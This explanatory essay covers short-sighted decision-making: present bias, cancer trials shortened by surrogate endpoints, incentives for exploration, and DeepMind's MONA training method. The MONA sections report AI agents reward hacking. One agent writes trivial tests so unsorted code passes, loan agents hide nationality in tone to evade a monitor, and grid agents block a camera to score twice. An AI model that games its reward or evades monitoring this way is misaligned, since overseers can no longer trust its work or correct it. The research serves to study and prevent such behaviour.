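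Removing options doesn't always help naive people, who sometimes start a project only because it offers an attractive later route that they will never take. Kleinberg and Oren point out that a designer may have to leave such a route in place. *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024) studies a version of the problem in which an organizer removes choices so that a person completes particular tasks on the way to finishing the project.

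### Why a one-step agent never asks for a lock

The fertilizer offer resembles the payment that got the four-step agent to start on its axe. Both were small compared with their effects, and both had to expire, because a farmer who can get free delivery at any time will wait.

Today, a person with β = ½ values tomorrow's task at 1 and would give up nearly that much to commit to doing it. A one-step agent values the task at 0 because neither the effort nor the payoff is part of its next reward. It has no plan to protect, and it would refuse any commitment that reduced that reward. An agent with a constant discount factor between 0 and 1 gives weight to later rewards, but it expects its later choices to match its current preferences, so a commitment device can't help it.

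An agent with a moving window that covers only today and tomorrow sees tomorrow's cost of 6 but not the payoff of 8 a day later, so it plans to skip the task. The next day the payoff is inside the window, and the agent does the task. This change of plan is an improvement, so a commitment device that enforced the original plan would do harm.

Because of these differences, an outsider must do more to motivate a one-step agent than a present-biased person. On the day of the task, an immediate payment of just over 2 gets the present-biased person to act, because the later benefit of 8 still counts for 4. The one-step agent needs just over 6, because the payment must offset all of the effort. Duflo and colleagues had to find a time when farmers were willing to act on their own plan to buy fertilizer, but they didn't have to persuade farmers that it was worth buying. No such time exists for a one-step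 agent, because it never makes a plan that it would be willing to act on.

Removing choices doesn't replace payment for a one-step agent either. The deadline worked on the student because she still wanted to pass the course. A one-step agent in her place would compare the 4 for a project with the 0 for quitting, and quit. A machine's designer could also remove quitting and every other action except the right one, but the designer would then be making all the machine's choices.

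## Cancer drug trials: research whose payoff comes after the patent

Even a drug company that plans decades ahead can neglect a treatment that takes decades to prove, because the law limits how long the company can profit from it. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this neglect in cancer research, where a trial's length depends largely on how long the patients live.

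### Why a slow trial earns less

A US patent lasts 20 years from the day the company files for it. Drug companies almost always file before they test a drug on patients, because a rival might file first. The company must then convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. For cancer, "effective" usually means that patients live longer, so a trial has to follow patients until enough have died to reveal a difference. The patent term keeps running during the trial, and once it ends, other companies can sell cheap copies.

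Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 show how much trial length can vary. One tested a drug on men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in all. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread, followed the men for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years. Both treatments lengthened life. A company paid for the short trial, and the National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for the long one.

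In the model that Budish and colleagues built, a successful drug reaches the market T years after filing. Let γ be society's yearly discount factor, which also allows for the chance that a better drug comes along, and let g be the company's. Counting each year at its discounted worth, the drug gives

society: γᵀ/(1 − γ) years of use

the company: (gᵀ − g²⁰)/(1 − g) years of profit.

Both numbers fall as T rises, and they should, since patients also want treatments sooner. The trouble is that the company's number falls faster. With γ at 0.95, these are the company's years as a share of society's:

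| Years to reach the market | Patient company, 20-year patent | Impatient company (g = 0.90), patent never expires | Impatient company, 20-year patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 43% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 29% | 19% |
| 18 | 10% | 19% | 4% |

The company in the first column looks as far ahead as society does. It neglects the 18-year treatment because its rewards stop too early, which is also why the ten-step planner gathers wood by hand in a four-step episode. The second column shows ordinary impatience, which might arise if managers are judged on this year's results. Unlike the farmers' present bias, this impatience comes from a discount factor that is steady but too low.

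Budish and colleagues' model separates the effects of impatience and the patent by splitting the company's share into one factor for each. They acknowledge that their data can't show which matters more, because both causes predict that companies will avoid slow trials. The most suggestive evidence is that public bodies funded essentially all of the about 120 trials that ran for more than 20 years and have a known sponsor. A 20-year patent would produce this pattern, but a very impatient company would avoid such trials too.

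### Fewer trials for patients who live longer

The researchers combined a national registry of cancer patients with a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 that lists which patients could enroll in each trial.

| Stage of cancer | Patients alive after five years | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (has come back) | not recorded, generally few | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (has spread to distant organs) | about 10% | 11,923 |
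| Regional (has spread nearby) | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Localized (has not spread) | about 70% | 6,083 |
| Prevention | – | about 500 |

They then divided the data into 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. Combinations with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. The pattern held after they adjusted for the number of patients or the years of life lost, and when they compared stages of the same cancer.

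This doesn't yet show neglect. Treatments for early cancers might be harder to improve, or patients might want new ones less. Even if the wait is the cause, a government planning for everyone's benefit would also favor quicker projects.

Comparing private with public funding helps with that last point. A 10-point rise in survival was associated with 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer private ones. (The paper reports the private relationship as 35% larger, but these figures make it about 50% larger.) The comparison is limited because about half the trials had no recorded sponsor, and because public funders may widen the gap by deliberately taking on trials that companies leave out.

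A later paper, *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, claims that its data contradict this finding, because companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, most of which have high survival rates. But these are also among the most common cancers, and Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, so both results can be true.

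### The blood cancer comparison

If the wait causes the neglect, shortening it should lead to more trials. Regulators had already shortened it for leukemias and lymphomas. Doctors can see within months whether a drug is clearing these cancers from the blood and bone marrow, and the FDA accepts such measurements as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for survival. Among the drug approvals that Budish and colleagues could check, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, compared with 53% for other cancers.

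Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or 59% more after adjusting for years of life lost. A survival rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 12% more trials for blood cancers but about 11% fewer for other cancers.

This is a natural experiment, in which researchers compare groups whose conditions differ for reasons outside the researchers' control. Its weakness is that blood cancers differ from solid tumors in many ways and may be easier to study. Budish and colleagues answer this objection well by looking at patients who die quickly. A surrogate saves little time in trials with these patients, so it should make little difference, and the two groups had about the same number of such trials. If blood cancers were easier to study in general, they should have had more trials here too. This doesn't rule out an advantage limited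 to blood cancers that kill more slowly.

Cancer prevention drugs fit the same pattern. The FDA had approved six of them. Four were approved on surrogate endpoints, including the cervical cancer vaccines, whose trials had to show that they prevented infection with the virus that causes the disease. The other two depended mainly on publicly funded trials.

Budish and colleagues also estimated the years of life lost because of the waiting. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, and the difference was larger where patients already lived longer. If other cancers had improved at the blood cancer rate, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, a gain of about 1.07 years of life per patient. For everyone diagnosed in the United States that year, the total is about 890,000 years of life.

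The estimate is very rough. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion, with a confidence interval of $7 billion to $172 billion, or 70,000 to 1.7 million years of life. The estimate measures the loss from long trials, not from short-sighted companies, because shorter trials would have helped even if every company were as patient as society.

### When the marker is wrong

A surrogate marker brings the reward forward, so the company doesn't have to become more patient or be paid extra, as the online shop's customers were. But somebody has to know that the marker predicts survival. The reward for a half-built axe raised the same difficulty, and a mistaken estimate there led the agent to the wrong choice.

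Suppose drugs of one type improve the marker 60% of the time and lengthen life 10% of the time, while drugs of another type do each 30% of the time. A company that can sell whatever improves the marker will develop the first type, although the second is three times as likely to lengthen life. In prostate cancer, for example, the blood level of a protein called PSA tends to rise with the extent of the disease but doesn't drive it, so a drug could lower PSA and leave survival unchanged.

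Trials of solid tumors often use two other surrogates. Cancer Today, a magazine for patients, defines progression-free survival as the time a person lives on a drug without the cancer advancing, and response rate as the percentage of patients whose cancer shrinks or disappears. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, examined 107 cancer drugs with 188 approved uses. Measuring progression-free survival instead of overall survival saved 11 months, and measuring response rate saved 19. Those are modest savings in a process that takes 6 to 15 years. Most cancer approvals are for late-stage disease, where the wait for survival results is already short. A company considering the 18-year prostate trial would need a marker that saved a decade.

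The evidence that these surrogates help patients is mixed. MDedge, a medical news service, describes a review of 59 cancer drugs with 85 approved uses, in which the cancer disappeared completely in a median of 6% of patients. Many of the drugs had been sold for years without confirmatory data.

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to give accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in another trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if that trial fails. But the company earns money from the drug during that trial, so it has little reason to hurry. In 2022, Congress let the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before approval.

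Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff counted the results in a 2024 paper. They looked at 46 cancer uses that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, so that each had more than five years of follow-up:

| Outcome | Uses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Converted to regular approval | 29 | 63% |
| Withdrawn | 10 | 22% |
| Still undecided | 7 | 15% |
| Shown to lengthen life or improve its quality | 20 | 43% |

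The last row overlaps with the others. It is smaller than the first because the FDA often accepts a second surrogate as confirmation. The other 57% aren't all useless, since some trials were unfinished and a trial can miss a real benefit if patients in the comparison group later take the drug. Still, patients took these drugs for years before anyone knew whether the drugs helped.

Finding a reliable marker is slow work that companies have little reason to do, because their rivals would benefit too. For heart disease, for example, the Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and LDL cholesterol as major risk factors. Later trials supported both as surrogates, and companies then developed many heart drugs that they could test more quickly by measuring one or the other.

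### Starting the clock later

A legislature could also leave the trials unchanged and start the period of protection when a drug reaches the market. If the company in the table were as patient as society and had 17 years of protection from approval, its share would be 58% however long the trial took. An impatient company would still favor quick drugs, because its share would be 35% with a 3-year wait and 16% with an 18-year wait.

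Existing law partly makes up for patent time lost during trials. Since 1984, some drugs have received an extra half-year of patent life for each year in trials, up to five extra years. A 2010 law gives certain biologic drugs 12 years of exclusive sales from approval. Budish and colleagues argue for giving drugs that take longer to develop more years of protection after approval. They reason that companies only attempt such drugs when they promise to be very profitable, and that these drugs are probably very valuable to patients too. The argument depends on simplified assumptions, including that profit is the same fraction of social value for every drug. Longer protection also means patients pay high prices for longer.

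Subsidies for slow trials would work against both impatience and the patent limit, but the government would then have to choose the projects.

### Why early success is the wrong thing to reward

Patents and surrogate endpoints both reward success, but surrogate endpoints do so sooner. When nobody knows which approach works, early rewards can discourage people from finding out. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models this as a bandit problem in which an employer wants a worker to explore, and shows that the best pay scheme tolerates or even rewards early failure and rewards long-term success.

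The first slot machine example shows why. Suppose the familiar machine is a method that succeeds half the time and the new one is an untried method with a 0.2 probability of always succeeding. The table gives a worker's expected pay over two periods if each rewarded success pays 1.

| Pay scheme | Familiar method twice | New method first |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for success in both periods | 1.0 | 0.8 |
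| Pay for success in the second period only | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| The same, but dismissal after a failure in the first | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| The same, but no result from the first period until the end | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The worker has a reason to explore only in the second row. The third and fourth rows show why Manso also considers job security and timely feedback essential. As with the slot machine, the employer gains overall only if more than three periods follow the first try.

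One drawback of the scheme is that a worker who does nothing in the first period still expects 0.5, so the extra 0.1 has to be enough to make exploring worth the effort.

Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory, where people ran a simulated business. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all profits, and some a share of profits from the second half only. Those paid only from second-half profits explored more and were more likely to discover a better strategy. The threat of dismissal weakened the effect.

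### Long grants and short ones

University scientists face a similar choice when they apply for grants. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared two ways of funding biologists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, funds people instead of specific projects. Its grants run for five years, the first review is lenient, and a scientist who isn't renewed gets two more years of reduced funding. The standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the government's main funder of medical research, pays for a defined project for three to five years, and the money stops if the grant isn't renewed.

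The researchers compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and relied on ordinary government grants. They gave more weight to the comparison scientists whose records most resembled those of the Hughes group, and measured how each group's output changed after the appointments.

Based on the comparison, the Hughes scientists published 39% more papers than they otherwise would have, and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. They also moved into newer topics and had 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

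The near doubling of the most-cited papers is stronger evidence that the work itself changed than the increase in flops is. Azoulay and colleagues regard the flops as a sign of risk-taking, since the increase would be hard to explain if Hughes had only picked scientists who were about to do well. But the flops rose by about as much as total output, so they could reflect more papers rather than more risk.

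The comparison can't isolate the effect of grant length. Hughes scientists also got more money, prestige and freedom, and weighting by past records can't adjust for promise that the Hughes judges saw but the records didn't show. All of these scientists had already proved themselves. A funder that tolerates early failure from unproven applicants will have more trouble telling a bold project that hasn't worked yet from a bad one.

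## MONA: a one-step learner paid by a far-sighted overseer

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method for training AI agents called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Training credits each action with the reward for that step plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. What happens later never affects the credit, much as a grant committee funds a project based on how promising it looks, before anyone knows how it will turn out.

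In most of the earlier cases, someone rewarded a neglected action because the optimizer had too little foresight to choose it. MONA removes the agent's foresight by design, because an agent that plans far ahead can also plan to cheat.

### Cheating that takes several steps

Reward hacking means getting high reward through behavior the designer didn't want. In multi-step reward hacking, the agent needs at least two steps to get that reward. For example, it might first tamper with a sensor and later exploit the false reading.

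Developers usually deal with reward hacking by noticing it and correcting the reward, which works only if they can recognize the bad behavior. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they always will. Their example is Move 37 by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. In Go this does no harm because the rules determine who won. But when the reward is imperfect, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a plan that nobody understands is brilliant or exploits a mistake in the reward.

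### What the agent maximizes

At each step, a MONA agent learns to choose the action a that maximizes

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where s is the current state, rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves what can happen afterwards. Ordinary reinforcement learning would replace rᴬ with the rewards that the agent goes on to collect.

If the approval equals the best achievable future return, the one-step agent behaves optimally, as in the shaping recipe for the axe. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result that requires less of the overseer. Suppose the approval is the return that an expert, possibly far from perfect, would get by taking over after the agent's action. The agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state, and can do better than an agent that copies the expert, because at each step it picks the best action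 given what the expert would do next.

The paper's main theorem concerns control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by setting that thing directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, this incentive exists wherever a path of arrows runs from the action, through that thing, to a reward that the agent is trained on.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state and, through it, every later one. The rewards from all these states count, so the agent has a control incentive over all later states and rewards. Under MONA, only the two rewards for the current step count, so the agent has a control incentive over those rewards and the current state, but nothing later.

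One of the two rewards is the approval, so the agent can still gain by making a bad action look useful to a human rater. The theorem also covers only the incentives this training creates. An agent might set up a hack by accident because the first step happened to earn approval, or it might pursue a goal it picked up from another part of its training.

### Three tasks with loopholes

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks they designed to contain a multi-step hack. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier actions.

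In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a small programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the ten tests together covered the problem. The reward for the code was mainly the share of those tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting made the code eight characters shorter, which increased its reward by 0.016. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. On a separate set of good tests, the MONA agents did better than the ordinary ones, although they had earned less reward in training.

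When the agent writes a test, a useful one earns no more than a useless one. A useful test helps only at the next step, by making the code easier to write, and MONA gives the test-writing step no credit for that.

The second task was to approve or reject invented loan applications without considering nationality. The agent summarized each application and then decided from the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers rigged the data so that the "correct" decision always matched the applicant's nationality (Welsh applicants accepted, English ones rejected) but matched their finances only 70% of the time. Each correct decision earned 1 and each wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

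The ordinary agents scored above 0.4 and still avoided the monitor's penalty. They had learned to describe English applicants in a more negative tone, and to read that tone when they made the decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4 with or without the change.

A mistake in one experiment suggests that the monitor did not teach the ordinary agents to hide their reasoning. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, which rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but the agent still used tone instead. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began.

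The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a puzzle on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to earn the reward only once. If the agent first pushes one box in front of the camera, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn the reward twice. One-step agents with accurate approval pushed in a single box, while agents with a longer horizon learned to block the camera.

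These results show that the incentive works as the theorem predicts, but they are weak evidence of how often agents would find such hacks in ordinary work. The language tasks have only two steps, and the researchers told the coding agent to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve its code. In a fourth task, two agents bid against each other in auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to collude, but it didn't, so the comparison with MONA was uninformative.

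MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the coding task, the agent could write code that recognizes each test input and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacks are usually easier to catch, provided the designer makes each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

In Camera Dropbox the researchers could control the overseer's accuracy. They calculated the exact value of every state for an agent that does the task as intended, then added random errors and used the result as the overseer's approval.

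One-step agents failed the task more often when the overseer's estimates had larger errors, because a move in the wrong direction is only slightly worse than a move in the right one. It wastes two steps, the move itself and the move back, which makes it 0.02 worse. If the error in the overseer's estimate for each state has a standard deviation of 0.1, the wrong move looks better about 44% of the time.

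An agent that looks a few steps further ahead can see a box drop into the hole, which is worth 1, and an error of that size rarely hides a difference that large. The researchers therefore tried agents that count real rewards for a fixed number of steps and rely on approval for everything after that. Even with very noisy approval, they found a horizon at which the agent did the task well without blocking the camera. At longer horizons, the hack came back.

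The safe horizon depended on how complicated the hack was. When the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, the researchers could lengthen the horizon further without causing hacking. In a real task, the designer wouldn't know how many steps a hack takes and would have to guess cautiously.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task, but it was less prone to hacking than an agent with very noisy approval. So the short horizon is the main protection against hacking, while the agent's usefulness comes mostly from the approval.

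### When the approval depends on results

An overseer could make approval more accurate by trying out each action and seeing what follows. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on the loan task. For each summary the agent wrote, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the agent received that decision's score as approval.

The hack returned, with the agent learning to write summaries whose tone conveyed nationality. The frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to. The agent was still a one-step learner, but the approval it received now included the result of the later step.

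The researchers list six ways to produce approval, which they rank from safest to least safe:

| Source of the approval | What limits it or goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent learns only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action is if the agent carries on | The agent learns only steps whose use the overseer can see |
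| A stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a successful hack and report only that the reward will be high |
| The overseer finishes the task, perhaps in a simulator, and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can learn any hack that works in the simulator |
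| The overseer measures what the agent really achieves | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The second also lets an overseer approve a step they would never have thought of.

### Approving an experiment before its result

MONA can encourage experiments even though it ignores their results. The value of information is an expectation that an overseer can calculate before the experiment, so the overseer can reward the decision to run it without waiting for the result.

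In the first slot machine example, where the new machine has a 0.2 chance of being good, a trial adds 0.1 on average to each later play. With ten plays left, nine come after the trial, so the overseer gives the trial an approval of 0.9. The one-step agent values the new machine at 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 and the familiar one at 0.5, so it tries the new machine.

The learner's next choice needs no approval, because immediate reward is enough to guide it. If the new machine gave a reward of 1, it now has the higher immediate reward, and if it gave nothing, the familiar machine does.

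If a trainer instead waited for the result and credited the trial with what it actually added, the credit would be 4.5 one time in five and zero otherwise. The average is the same 0.9, but the forecast gives the agent 0.9 on every attempt. The forecast therefore rewards even a well-chosen trial that fails, which Manso found essential for getting workers to explore.

The overseer's estimate can be wrong by a wide margin without changing the choice. Suppose the overseer misjudges the chance that the new machine is good, while its true chance stays at 0.2:

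| Overseer's estimate | Approval for trying | Agent's total for trying | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | familiar machine |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.38 | familiar machine |
| 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.56 | new machine |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | new machine |
| 0.6 | 2.70 | 2.90 | new machine |

The choice changes when the overseer's estimate is about 0.07, a third of the true chance. With 100 plays left it changes at 0.006, so the overseer can be less accurate about a promising option when the game is longer.

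An overseer who is too pessimistic loses more than one who is too optimistic, especially over many plays. The pessimistic overseer loses 0.6 over ten plays and 9.6 over 100. An optimistic overseer who believes the chance is 0.2 when it is 0.01 loses about 0.45 over ten plays and nothing more after that, because the first play reveals the truth. The loss would keep growing only if new machines kept appearing for the overseer to overrate.

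The overseer has to understand the experiment's purpose, though. In the noisy version of the game, where it takes two wins in a row to justify switching, an overseer who values each observation as if it were the last would give the first play zero approval, and the agent would never make it.

Investment works the same way. An overseer who knows what axes do can approve each of the three steps of building one. An overseer who has never seen an axe would think the agent was wasting time with a stone and a stick, and would not approve. If a MONA agent with the second overseer builds an axe by chance, it learns nothing from the success, whereas an agent in ordinary training could learn from it.

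### The price of staying understandable

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A MONA agent won't learn strategies that the overseer can't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. They think it would be difficult, if not impossible, for such an agent to discover Move 37.

For that reason the researchers advised against training the systems of early 2025 with MONA. Those systems could do only limited harm, and the researchers thought better monitoring should be tried first. They made an exception for cases where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable. They warned that training an agent against a weak monitor is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the behavior that the monitor can't detect survives. They recommended against combining a monitor's reward with full-horizon training unless the developer can tolerate an agent that disguises its reasoning.

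In 2018 Leike and colleagues, also at DeepMind, argued for nearly the opposite division of labor. Users would judge only outcomes, and the agent would work out which actions led to them. This approach assumes that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing the behavior that leads to it, and it allows agents to find solutions that no person would have recommended. They acknowledged that agents might exploit loopholes in the learned reward, which they considered possibly the greatest weakness of their proposal.

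The two proposals differ mainly on whether people can trust their judgment of an outcome. People who can reliably tell a good result from a fake one have little reason to give up the agent's foresight, but others should prefer to judge the steps if those are easier to judge, as they often are in experiments. A reviewer can see that a trial is well designed long before anyone knows whether the drug works, and a good trial of a useless drug looks like a failure if only results count.

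In the 2018 paper, Leike and colleagues suggested training simpler agents to help the user evaluate more capable ones, for instance by summarizing a novel's plot or checking whether a paper's experiments were sound. Such help could also let a MONA overseer approve more kinds of step, although the assistants' mistakes might add up.

### A pilot with a learned overseer

Approval can be calculated from a perfect solution only for toy problems. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (March 2026), the independent researcher Heath instead tried approval that a program learns from examples.

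He first checked the data that the DeepMind team had released from its own training runs:

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, learned approval (best of Heath's runs) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original paper reported but are not a new replication, since they come from the original runs.

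For the third row, Heath trained two simple statistical models on sampled moves. One predicted the probability that a move would lead to the intended behavior, and the other predicted the probability that it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. None of his learned overseers led to strong reward hacking, but the agents mostly failed the task.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath's training runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The best run lasted 1,536 steps, enough for only about thirty full-length attempts at the puzzle. Most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and longer training might bring back either the skill or the cheating.

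The design also leaves out the hardest part of the problem, because a model can learn to predict hacking only if somebody can label examples of it, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that the overseer can't recognize. A more demanding test would train the approval model only on judgments from people who don't know that the camera can be blocked.

### How foresight can come back

An overseer who sees an agent collect 21 units of wood with an axe it made by accident would want to approve axe-making next time. If the overseer does this by basing approval directly on observed results, repeated retraining can restore the foresight that MONA removed.

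Suppose the first agent always gathers wood and never builds, even when it finds a partly made axe. The trainer records how much wood the agent later collects from each situation, including the rare ones in which random actions have left an axe unfinished, and uses those totals as approval for a second agent. It then uses the second agent's results as approval for a third, and so on. Each agent is a one-step learner. The table shows what building and gathering are worth to each new agent in three situations. The agent chooses the action with the larger number.

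| Round of retraining | No axe begun, 10 steps left | One building step done, 9 left | Two done, 8 left |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | build 9, gather 10 | build 8, gather 9 | build 21, gather 8 |
| Second | build 9, gather 10 | build 21, gather 9 | build 21, gather 19 |
| Third | build 21, gather 10 | build 21, gather 19 | build 21, gather 19 |

After the first round, the agent finishes an axe that needs one more step. After the second, it also finishes an axe that needs two more steps. After the third, it makes an axe from nothing and collects the full 21 units, as a ten-step planner would. This procedure is policy iteration, a standard way to solve the full long-horizon problem. It would teach an agent to block the camera in the same way, one step of the plan per round.

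Selection among finished agents can have a similar effect. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommendation system that can turn a user named Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob values the first conspiracy video at −100, but it changes his views, and he values each later one at 100. Leaving him alone is worth 10 a step. A one-step system leaves him alone, because 10 is more than −100. But suppose a company runs several such systems in a ten-step trial, one of which happens to show conspiracy videos, and keeps the one with the highest score. It will keep the conspiracy system, which scores 800 while the others score 100.

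A short horizon protects Bob in that example but harms the user in another. Clickbait gets more attention today but loses the user's trust later, so a one-step recommender always chooses it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A MONA overseer could keep the short horizon and subtract the expected loss of trust from the approval, but somebody would have to anticipate that loss.

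Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly myopic. In the axe example, each agent's training code would show a one-step learner, and the long horizon would appear only in how the trainer produced the approval for the next round.

A trainer who never looked at results would avoid this but could never correct an overseer who misunderstands axes. As a compromise, the trainer can let results prompt an investigation without letting them set the reward. The overseer watches the accidental attempt, works out that the axe made gathering faster, and approves building axes for that reason. If the attempt had succeeded by blocking a camera, the same investigation might expose the trick, whereas copying the score into the reward would reinforce it.
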